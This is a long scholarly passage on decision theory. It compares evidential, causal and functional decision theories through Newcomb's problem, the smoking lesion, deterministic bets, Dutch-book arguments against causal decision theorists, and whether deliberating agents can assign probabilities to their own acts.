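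According to the tickle defence, if agents could tell from their own beliefs and desires what the predictor had forecast, their choice would give no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, and the disagreement would disappear. Neal rules this out by requiring that, given the choice, nothing the agent knows changes the probability that the prediction is right. He argues that this condition can be met because people with the same beliefs and desires can still follow different decision rules, and decades of debate show that careful thinkers make mistakes about which rule is rational.

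### Two arguments about the same boxes

The argument for taking both boxes appeals to dominance:

1. The opaque box already contains the million or nothing, and the agent's choice can't affect which.
2. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000.
3. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing.
4. If one act would turn out better than another in every state that the agent can't affect, the agent shouldn't take the other.
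5. So the agent should take both boxes.

McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* shows why the restriction in premise 4 matters, using an example by James Joyce. A man in a rough neighborhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10. Whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, the driver saves $10 by refusing. But refusing causes the man to smash the windshield, which costs $100 to repair, so the driver should pay. Causal theorists conclude that dominance applies only to states the act doesn't influence. Defenders of EDT also exclude states that the act is evidence about, so they reject premise 4.

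The opposing argument is known as "Why ain'cha rich?":

1. People who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000.
2. The agent has no reason to think that it is an exception.
3. So it should expect $990,000 if it takes one box and $11,000 if it takes both.
4. An agent that wants only money should take the act on which it expects the most.
5. So the agent should take one box.

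Causal theorists accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Most people who take one box had $1 million waiting for them, and most people who take both did not, so the averages come from people in different situations. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box and would want you to take both boxes whether it was full or empty.

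On this view, the one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, grant that someone could design a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the act that comes first alphabetically. But they object that this reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They also argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, not to how people reach their decisions, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

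The weak point of this rejoinder is the word "predictably", because once the predictor has filled the boxes, it is too late to become more predictable. But Yudkowsky and Soares identify a real difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to put in the million. It would never commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't remove the lesion. So causal theorists can agree that an agent gains by being a one-boxer before the prediction, and still deny that it gains by taking one box afterwards.

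### Choosing a theory before the prediction

Sjölander's legislator, who wants to know which decision theory to teach everyone, chooses before the predictor does. Sjölander lets the theory that people follow affect the prediction, perhaps through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor can measure. If the small prize is x and the large one is z, the average payoff when everyone follows theory d is

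x × P(take both, under d) + z × (1 − P(predicted to take both, under d))

If everyone follows CDT, they all take both boxes and gain x. But switching them from EDT to CDT may raise the probability of a two-box prediction by some amount Δ, which costs them z × Δ. They therefore earn more under CDT only if Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

EDT applies the same threshold to a different quantity. It recommends one box when the probability of having been predicted to take both is more than 0.001 higher among people who take both than among people who take one. With a 99% accurate predictor, this difference is 0.98. But suppose the predictor relies only on age and sex, which happen to be very good guides to how people choose. Teaching everyone CDT wouldn't change anyone's age or sex, so Δ would be zero and people would earn $1,000 more with CDT than with EDT. If she could instead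 detect which theory people had learned, and was 99% accurate whichever it was, Δ would be 0.98 and people would earn $979,000 more with EDT.

Sjölander adds that a theory that randomizes may beat both. For example, if the predictor predicts whichever act is more likely, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time always gets the million and averages $1,000,490.

Sjölander's condition shows that which theory earns more depends on how the predictor achieves its 99% success rate, as well as on the rate itself. The condition doesn't settle what to do once the contents of the boxes are fixed, because a two-boxer can wish they had learned EDT and still take the extra $1,000.

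### How the predictor does it

Neal argues that the right choice for someone facing the boxes also depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would sort people into categories, such as philosophy students, and look up how often people in each category have taken one box. He thinks one should take both boxes with such a predictor, and supports this with a simpler case in which the predictor doesn't examine anyone individually.

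In this impersonal version, the predictor estimates what most people in a city would do. If most would take one box, she puts the million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves everybody's empty. Suppose you know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, think the two equally likely, and regard yourself as typical. Your own choice is then evidence about the majority. Given that you take one box, the probability that the million is there is

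(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The expected payoff is $800,000 given that you take one box and $201,000 given that you take both, so EDT recommends taking one. But if anyone in the city gets the million, everyone does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than neighbors who take one. If we pooled results from many cities, half with the million in the boxes and half without, we would get the same two averages. As in the smoking lesion, this is confounding: one-boxers average more only because most of them live in cities where the boxes contain the million.

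Neal extends the point to predictions about individuals. He argues that you should take both boxes if you know what hidden causes link your choice to the prediction, whatever they are, so you should also take both if you don't know. Ahmed rejects this step because your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box before you learn the causes, but not afterwards. You therefore face a different problem once you learn them, and a different act may be rational. Anyone who assumes that this change in the evidence doesn't matter has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

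Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts in detail. If a mind is whatever carries out the right processes, the simulation would be conscious and would have the same experiences as the original. Someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they are real, taking one box loses them $1,000. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With an even chance of each, the counterfactual expectation of taking one box exceeds that of taking both by

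0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

so CDT itself recommends one box.

This conclusion holds only if the simulated person cares how much money the real one gets, and Neal argues that it would be bizarre for them not to. It also holds only if accurate prediction requires a conscious copy, which is more doubtful. We can find out what a calculator will show for 6288 + 1048 by doing the sum on paper, without copying its circuits. If a predictor could work out a person's decision by a similar shortcut, the person would know that they were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

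### The past, the laws or the algorithm

The two sides agree about the money, the probabilities and what causes what, but disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent asks what would happen if it took one box. McNamara illustrates the choice with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred teeters on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One friend says if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another says Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. The first friend holds the past fixed, including the absence of a net. The second holds Fred's character fixed and changes the past to fit the jump, which philosophers call backtracking.

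In Newcomb's problem, CDT holds the past fixed, so the opaque box's contents stay the same whatever the agent does. A backtracking counterfactual instead holds the predictor's reliability fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice. Most causal theorists follow Lewis in thinking that backtracking counterfactuals don't describe an act's effects and so shouldn't guide decisions. But when the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent that has just left with $1,000 will make the odd claim that it would have got nothing if it had taken only the opaque box. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the agent is then imagining that a predictor it knows to be perfect made a mistake.

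Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. It doesn't hold the prediction or the contents of the box fixed. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because they compute the same sum. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the agent's decision function, so if the output were different, the prediction would be different too. An FDT agent therefore takes one box. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

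FDT and EDT give different recommendations in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it. An agent that sees the million knows what both boxes contain, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favor that its followers nearly always find the million, while followers of the other theories nearly always find the second box empty. A critic can answer that an agent already looking at the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

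FDT also faces a difficulty that CDT does not. Logic determines a function's output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They regard the problem as technical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses decision rules instead of acts and uses logical instead of physical causality. The paper also raises the problem that nobody can say how to find out, by observation or experiment, what a logical intervention would do. For example, we can't make 6288 + 1048 equal something else and see what changes, the way we can push a barometer needle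 and see whether a storm follows.

### Bets on the laws and the past

Holding the past fixed causes trouble for CDT even without a predictor. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time determine everything that happens. If you had acted differently, then either the past would have been different or some event would have violated the laws. Lewis's account of closeness allows a small violation just before the act, which he called a miracle, to keep the earlier past the same.

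Ahmed turns this into a bet, as McNamara explains. Let L be a statement of the deterministic laws, and suppose you are almost certain that it is true. You can bet on L or against it, and you win $1 if you are right and lose nothing if you are wrong. You should obviously bet on L. But suppose L is true and you bet on it. In the closest world where you bet against it instead, a miracle has occurred, so L is false and you win there too. So whenever betting on L would win, betting against it would also win. CDT therefore permits you to bet against something you are almost certain of and can't influence. It even requires this if you think there is any chance that L would be false whichever bet you took.

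In Ahmed's second case, H is a statement about the state of the world in the distant past. You know that if L is true, then H determines that you will take the first of two bets, and the falsity of H determines that you will take the second. The payoffs are as follows:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Second bet | win $10 | lose $1 |

You can't affect the distant past, and the second bet is better by $9 whether or not H is true, so CDT recommends it. But you are almost certain that you will win $1 if you take the first bet and lose $1 if you take the second, so EDT recommends the first. Most people find EDT's recommendation clearly right.

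In the second case, the argument for taking the second bet is the same dominance argument that supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Adam Elga concludes that anyone sympathetic to CDT is under pressure to take the second bet. Someone who finds taking that bet absurd has a reason to distrust the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem too, unless they can explain why the cases differ.

### Repairing the counterfactual

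Gallow wants to keep two claims that seem incompatible. The first is that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws. The second is that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz describes the proposal in a 2023 blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with structural equations, but requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. If a model contains your act and whether anything breaks the laws, changing the act leaves the laws intact, so betting against them would lose. If a model contains your act and the initial conditions, changing the act doesn't change the initial conditions. But no model can contain all three variables, because the laws and the initial conditions together determine the act. Gallow therefore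 denies that the two claims together imply that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same.

Schwarz objects that Gallow's account has strange implications for packages of bets. On this account, you should accept a bet that the laws hold and also a bet that the initial conditions were as they were. But no model can represent a single bet that pays exactly what these two would pay together, so the account doesn't determine whether you should accept it.

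Another of Schwarz's objections uses a vaguer description of the laws, one that gives their general form but leaves one number open. Together with the initial conditions, this description no longer settles whether some famous event took place, so a single model can contain the description, the initial conditions and a bet that the event never happened. If one value of the missing number would have led to a history in which you make the bet and the event never happens, the model implies that you would win. Gallow replies in the comments that his theory could allow only sufficiently natural variables. That might exclude the vague description, but Schwarz worries that a rule strict enough to exclude artificial variables would also exclude the variable for whether the laws hold, which the repair relies on.

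McNamara instead lets context decide what a counterfactual holds fixed. Whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in the Korean War depends on whether we have modern technology or his own in mind. McNamara represents the context with a question whose answer stays fixed when we imagine a different act. The act must not influence the answer, and every possible answer must be compatible with every act. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true. Holding the answer fixed makes betting on L worth nearly $1 and betting against it worth nearly nothing.

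The bet on the past raises two questions, whether H is true and whether L is true. Holding H fixed favors the second bet, but holding L fixed favors the first, because if L is true, the first bet wins $1 and the second loses $1. We can't hold both fixed, since H and L together rule out the second bet. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed and shows that the counterfactual expectations then equal the conditional ones, so an agent following this version of CDT takes the first bet. In Newcomb's problem he finds only one suitable question, how much money is in the opaque box, so an agent following his theory still takes both boxes.

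One could ask instead whether the predictor is accurate. If she is, taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. McNamara replies that the predictor's accuracy isn't independent of the choice, because once she has made her prediction, the agent's act makes it right or wrong. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply if we ask whether L is true. Suppose the predictor worked out the agent's choice long ago from L and the state of the world. The agent can't influence whether L is true, and as long as it is, taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. By the reasoning used for the bet on the past, the theory should then hold nothing fixed and recommend taking one box. McNamara could reply that nobody discussing Newcomb's problem is asking about the laws of nature, but then the rational choice would depend on how much we are told about the predictor's method,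 even if the boxes, the payoffs and her accuracy stay the same.

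## Betting arguments for making counterfactual and conditional expectations agree

Arguments about Newcomb's problem often stall because each side finds the other's choice obviously wrong. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, worries that trading examples will end in "an unproductive clash of intuitions". Betting arguments are meant to avoid this by showing that an agent would give money away, which is bad by the agent's own standards whichever decision theory it follows.

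A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee it a loss. In an example from *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), Alan is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that not all of them are. He is therefore willing to pay £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if all whales are mammals, and £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if not. If he buys both, he spends £1.10 and gets back £1 either way.

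The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookie can do this to anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability but, with some limits on which bets count, can't do it to anyone whose odds obey them. It is less clear what this proves, since Alan can refuse to bet, and a bookie who took the other side of both bets would hand him a sure £0.10. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the argument, thought that odds like Alan's were a kind of inconsistency. That seems right here, since he values two tickets at a total of £1.10 when together they are certain to pay £1.

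The bookie must not use information that the agent lacks, because even a rational agent can lose money to a better-informed opponent.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

CDT agents end up poorer than EDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but they never lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which they do. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, so she filled both if she expected the buyer to take neither. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other random device whose outcome the seller can't foresee.

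Any box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly. The conditional expectation of buying is therefore 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, and EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed and uses the buyer's probabilities from before the decision. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full if she predicted no purchase or box 2, and box 2 is full if she predicted no purchase or box 1, so

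P(box 1 full) + P(box 2 full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

This is at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability one-half or more, and CDT values that box at $1.50 or more. If the buyer's probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, box 2 is full with probability 0.6, so CDT values it at $1.80, while its price is $1. Buyers who follow CDT therefore always buy, and they lose 25 cents on average. They know in advance that they will regret buying, because once they have paid, they will think the box is probably empty.

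Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday. A CDT buyer expects to buy a box, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose $0.25. It pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by turning down both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, which suggests that the problem is Tuesday's choice.

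### Ways out for the buyer

A causal theorist can deny that the seller could predict such a buyer, because no decision in this problem is stable. A buyer who becomes sure of taking box 1 should think that box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, and a buyer who becomes sure of taking neither should think that each box is at least 75% likely to be full. Neal argues that an agent facing a similar problem will keep changing its mind until time runs out, which amounts to choosing at random. Forbidding randomization would then in effect forbid CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to this problem.

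Neal's argument may hold for some human buyers, but it doesn't hold for a program. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller who has read the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however it deliberates. If the buyer has a coin, a seller who can see it being tossed could respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a CDT buyer wouldn't do it. The seller also needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer will value one of them at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys will contain 94.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

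In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that the case assumes. He thinks an agent should evaluate its acts with the probabilities it has when it chooses, after deliberation has changed them. On this view, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, a buyer torn evenly between the boxes gains 50 cents on average, while EDT agents gain nothing. If the seller can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. His theory therefore no longer tells the buyer to make a losing purchase, but it needs an extra principle to rule one out.

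The same approach handles a Dutch book that Ahmed proposed. Pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that you would press it, and earns you $1 if she predicted that you wouldn't. Afterwards you can bet on her accuracy, winning $0.50 if she was right and losing $1.50 if she was wrong. You trust her, so you will take the bet. If you press, you then lose $0.50 whatever she predicted. Yet if you start out thinking she probably predicted a press, you will find pressing the better act. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that deliberation should change this starting belief. There is a stable state in which you are confident that you won't press and expect to gain $0.50, and he thinks CDT should require the best stable state. Versions of CDT that accept any stable state may still allow the loss.

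Other repairs change how the buyer treats risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that in a related case CDT takes the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, and in their case risk aversion would have to be strong to prevent the purchase. A seller who is right 90% of the time can put $9 in the boxes and still make 10 cents per sale on average. A CDT buyer would then have to be cautious enough to refuse at least an even chance of gaining $8 against losing $1. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it more promising to give the buyer several probability distributions and have it judge each act by its lowest expected value across them. Such a buyer buys neither box but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The case therefore counts heavily against CDT with a single, fixed probability distribution,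 but much less against holding the past fixed.

### A bet against any gap

The case of the two boxes needs a particular kind of predictor. Abram Demski seeks a more general result in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and in a revised argument from 2020. He argues that a bookie can exploit any difference between an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations of an act, provided the agent gives the act positive probability. He intends this to hold for every analysis of counterfactuals, including those that track logical dependence instead of physical causes.

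For an act a, let C be its counterfactual expectation and E its conditional expectation. The revised argument runs as follows.

1. Before the choice, the bookie offers a certificate at a price of 2d. If the agent takes act a and gets utility U, the certificate pays C − U when C is greater than E, and U − C when C is less than E. If the agent takes any other act, it is void.
2. The agent values the certificate at P(a) × |C − E|, the probability of the act times the size of the gap. If 2d is less than this, the agent buys.
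3. During the choice, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for d. The agent can combine this sale with any act.
4. If the agent considers a, it now expects U to be C, so the certificate is worth nothing and selling is better. If it considers another act, the certificate is void and selling is again better.
5. The agent sells whatever it does, and has lost d.

The figures for the smoking lesion give an instance. The counterfactual expectation of smoking was −35 and the conditional expectation −56. Smokers get a utility of −90 if they have cancer and 10 if they don't. The certificate therefore pays 55 to a smoker who gets cancer, costs a smoker who stays healthy 45, and is void for anyone who abstains. Suppose the agent thinks it is 50% likely to smoke. Beforehand, the certificate is worth

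0.5 × (0.66 × 55 − 0.34 × 45) = 0.5 × 21 = 10.5

so the agent gladly pays 4 for it. During the choice, the agent asks what smoking would bring about, and uses the 45% cancer rate that would result if everyone smoked:

0.45 × 55 − 0.55 × 45 = 0

It sells the certificate back for 2, smokes, and is 2 worse off than if it had never met the bookie.

### Refusing the early bet

The agent prices the certificate by conditioning on smoking before the choice, but by treating smoking as an intervention during the choice. One commenter objected that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs, so the agent should still believe that the certificate is valuable if it smokes. The agent can believe this, but selling the certificate is now part of its choice, so CDT also applies to the sale.

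Other critics suggested that the agent changes its price because it has learned which act it is taking. Demski answers that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. He adds that even an agent that did learn something shouldn't buy a bet it will sell at a loss whatever it learns.

This second answer lets the causal theorist resist the argument. An agent that foresees the second offer knows it will pay 4 and get back 2, so it should refuse the certificate. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed the same weakness in the simplest extension of their own case, in which the seller lets the buyer undo the purchase for a small fee. A buyer who expects to pay the fee won't buy, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put their extra offer before the sale. Demski's bookie succeeds only if the agent overlooks the second offer or doesn't know about it, and in the latter case the bookie has information that the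 agent lacks.

Changing the order of events restores most of the betting argument. Suppose the agent already owns the certificate and knows that the bookie will offer 2 for it during the choice. Beforehand, the agent values the certificate at 10.5 but foresees selling it for 2, so it would pay up to 8.5 to have the offer withdrawn. If the agent pays 3, it ends up exactly 3 worse off than if it had simply refused the offer, whether or not it smokes and whether or not it gets cancer. The agent may still come out ahead, because it started with a valuable certificate, but it has paid to prevent a sale that it was free to refuse. The same argument works for any gap between the two expectations, as long as the act has positive probability and the agent can't bind itself in advance.

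### Where the uncertainty comes from

An agent that can work out what it will do gives that act probability 1. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is sure it will take both boxes thinks the million is there with probability 0.01, so its counterfactual and conditional expectations for taking both boxes are both $11,000. The two expectations can differ only for taking one box. The agent gives that act probability zero, so a certificate that depends on it is worthless from the start. A causal theorist can therefore accept everything Demski proves and keep the disagreement about Newcomb's problem.

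Demski grants that his argument doesn't cover acts the agent is sure it won't take. He replies that real agents are seldom certain of their own decisions, partly because decisions take time to work out. He also thinks a decision theory should give good advice to agents that don't already follow it. Causal theorists can hardly object, since they rely on the same idea when they use the smoking lesion against EDT. The people in that story can't all be following EDT or CDT.

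The Dutch book also requires the agent to be unsure what it will *choose*, and forced exploration gives every act a positive probability without creating that uncertainty. Suppose the agent always prefers act b, but a random device makes it take act a 1% of the time. A commenter pointed out that the agent will then sell the certificate along with b, when it is void anyway. When the device imposes a, the agent never decides whether to sell, so it keeps the certificate and collects, which means it has no sure loss. Demski accepts that this agent escapes, but says that CDT would still advise selling if the agent asked what to do along with a. That is a weaker complaint, because nobody loses money by it.

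Bets can also change the choice they are about. A commenter on the earlier version imagined an agent that would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The conditional expectation of going right is terrible, even though going right would do no harm. If a bet makes the right-hand path the best act, an undamaged agent will take it too. Going right is then no longer evidence of damage, so the gap between the two expectations that the bookie wanted to exploit disappears. The revised argument mostly avoids this problem. During the choice, the certificate is worth nothing whichever act the agent takes, and the bookie's offer is the same for every act, so the ranking of the acts doesn't change. Demski still has to assume that the probability of each act stays the same when the agent can combine it with a sale. He can make the bets tiny, which helps unless two acts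 are almost tied.

The objection that the bookie knows too much is easier to answer. Demski's bookie needs only the two expectations and the probability of the act, all of which the agent knows. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller does predict the buyer, but someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes instead. If the seller never looks inside, she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does.

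### Whether an exploitable agent is irrational

EDT agents are vulnerable to Dutch books too. Several of these arguments use the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether an experimenter wakes a subject once or twice, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of one-half or one-third. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs a Dutch book against EDT agents in a version of this problem where the bookie knows only what the subject knows. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives one against CDT agents who answer one-third, complementing an earlier one against those who answer one-half. More generally, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions that make EDT and CDT inconsistent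 over time, any theory satisfying two attractive postulates can be exploited in a similar way. If every plausible theory is exploitable in some problem, a single Dutch book isn't enough to reject one of them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some inconsistencies are easier to excuse than others. A CDT agent that would commit to one box before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but takes both boxes afterwards, has an excuse because it can no longer influence the prediction. An EDT agent similarly changes its mind when it sees the contents of two transparent boxes. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's own case, nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with its earlier self only because Tuesday's choice has become its present choice.

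Some causal theorists accept even this. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case in which orthodox CDT leads people to pay to change a choice they have just made. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen which box you will end up with, and has put nothing in it, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before it. Suppose you took A. If you are going to swap, she foresaw that you would end up with B, so A holds −$100 and B holds nothing, and swapping leaves you $40 better off after the fee. If you are going to keep A, it holds nothing and B holds $100, so swapping would again have been better by $40. CDT therefore recommends swapping whichever box you took, and you will probably finish $60 down, whereas EDT agents keep their box and break even.

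According to Schwarz, Gallow's defence compares a person's successive selves to people who each act rationally but together ruin a common pasture. Schwarz objects that such tragedies require people with different aims, whereas these selves all want the same total payoff. He prefers the explanation that the set-up favors EDT agents because the predictor gives them better boxes. This is the usual answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", but it doesn't apply to the certificate, because a bookie who trades on the smoking lesion needs no predictor and offers everyone the same terms.

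A causal theorist can still insist that the change of perspective is correct, because an agent controls its present act and can only forecast its later ones. This position is consistent, but it implies that an agent may rationally pay to restrain a later self that has the same aims and information.

### What equality would require

If the argument works, it establishes that

E(U | A = a) = E(U | do(A = a))

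for every act a that has positive probability just before the choice. The equation doesn't say which side an agent should calculate first, or which side is wrong when they differ. In the smoking lesion, the self-knowledge that the tickle defence relies on closes the gap in favor of smoking, which CDT recommended all along. In Newcomb's problem, the gap could close in either direction. Backtracking counterfactuals would lead the agent to take one box, and enough self-knowledge would lead it to take both.

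Demski says his argument also constrains theories designed to recommend one-boxing. If a predictor is fairly good but knows no more about the agent's choice than the agent does, the choice isn't evidence about the prediction. An agent whose counterfactuals still make the prediction depend on the choice must then give up one-boxing or remain exploitable. Demski treats the equation as a test for theories of counterfactuals and doesn't conclude that agents should follow EDT, partly because he thinks agents that calculate directly from conditional expectations go wrong in other problems.

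The incentive to satisfy the equation is also weaker when the act is less likely. The certificate was worth 10.5 at a 50% chance of smoking, but with the same gap it would be worth 0.21 at a 1% chance. Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power, which can't avoid every small loss, might reasonably tolerate larger gaps for acts it rarely takes. At probability zero, the certificate is worth nothing, and a bookie can't exploit the agent's beliefs about the act, however wrong they are.

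## Acts the agent is sure it will not take

An agent that is certain of its choice can't calculate a conditional expectation for any other act. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, wants only money, and is certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and ends up with $10. Therefore

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

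which has no value. An agent following EDT has nothing to compare the $5 with, so it can't find out that it is about to make a mistake.

A program could easily be in this position. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. They point out that ordinary probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a deterministic program does with a given input follows logically from its code, so a perfect reasoner that knew its own code would know its own choice. Real programs can't work out everything that follows from their code, but they may still work out what they will choose.

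CDT seems to avoid the problem, but it needs a model in which the agent's act is a single variable with its own equation. An intervention deletes that equation, so E(U | do(A = a)) has a value even if the agent is certain it won't do a. Soares and Fallenstein observe, however, that an accurate description of a program would show the act arising from many transistors, and it isn't obvious where to intervene.

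### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Some philosophers think agents shouldn't have probabilities for acts they are still deciding about. If they are right, the question of what to do when such a probability is zero doesn't come up. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, made it a principle that a model of a decision must not contain probabilities for the available acts. Isaac Levi's slogan for the idea was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

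Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two theses. The weak one is that an agent choosing among several acts must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the act out. The strong one is that the agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the acts at all. The weak thesis doesn't forbid a probability of zero, because Levi distinguishes zero probability from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one-half is zero, but it could still happen.

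Spohn's main argument is that probabilities for acts play no role in an agent's choice, because the agent takes the act it likes best, however likely it was to do so. He also argues that, unlike other probabilities, these would not be reflected in the agent's bets. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with an agent that prefers act B to act A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. The agent will pay 10 for a bet that pays 15 if it does A, because it can then do A and gain 5. It won't pay 4 for a bet that pays 6 if it does A, because the gain would be only 2. Both bets cost two-thirds of the prize, so an agent that priced them by the probability of A would treat them alike.

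Levi's argument also uses bets:

1. An agent prefers act a to act b, and someone offers it a bet on a. It can now combine either act with taking or refusing the bet.
2. Taking the bet and doing a is at least as good as any other combination, as long as the bet costs no more than its prize.
3. So the agent will pay up to the full prize. If prices reveal probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will do a.
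4. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer an option.
5. So if agents had such probabilities, only the best acts would ever be options, and a rule of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Levi concludes that agents shouldn't have them. Rabinowicz objects to the third step, because being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt that the car will swerve. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it will do *a* may refuse to pay as much as the prize for a bet that it will. Levi replies that the agent is choosing the act and the bet together, which it can certainly carry out, and that only someone who had stopped deliberating could consider the bet by itself.

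In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek blames the strange prices of bets on one's own acts on the link between probabilities and prices. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. A bet on one's own act likewise changes the probability it was supposed to measure, because it gives one a new reason to do the act. This explains the strange prices better than the absence of any probability does, since nobody would conclude from the sleep example that Hájek has no idea whether he will sleep.

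Spohn's first argument doesn't depend on bets. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he grants that people can predict their own acts, even those they are currently deciding on. But he thinks such a prediction follows from the decision and contributes nothing to it. Rabinowicz answers that the prediction can help, because an agent may save time by not thinking hard about unattractive acts it is unlikely to choose. In Death in Damascus, the woman's probabilities for staying and fleeing also affect where she expects Death to be, and so which act looks better to her.

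Giving up these probabilities would mean giving up many others. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, which would worry his wife. Suppose she is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10% likely if he goes to Italy. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will worry, the probability that he goes to Iraq must be

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

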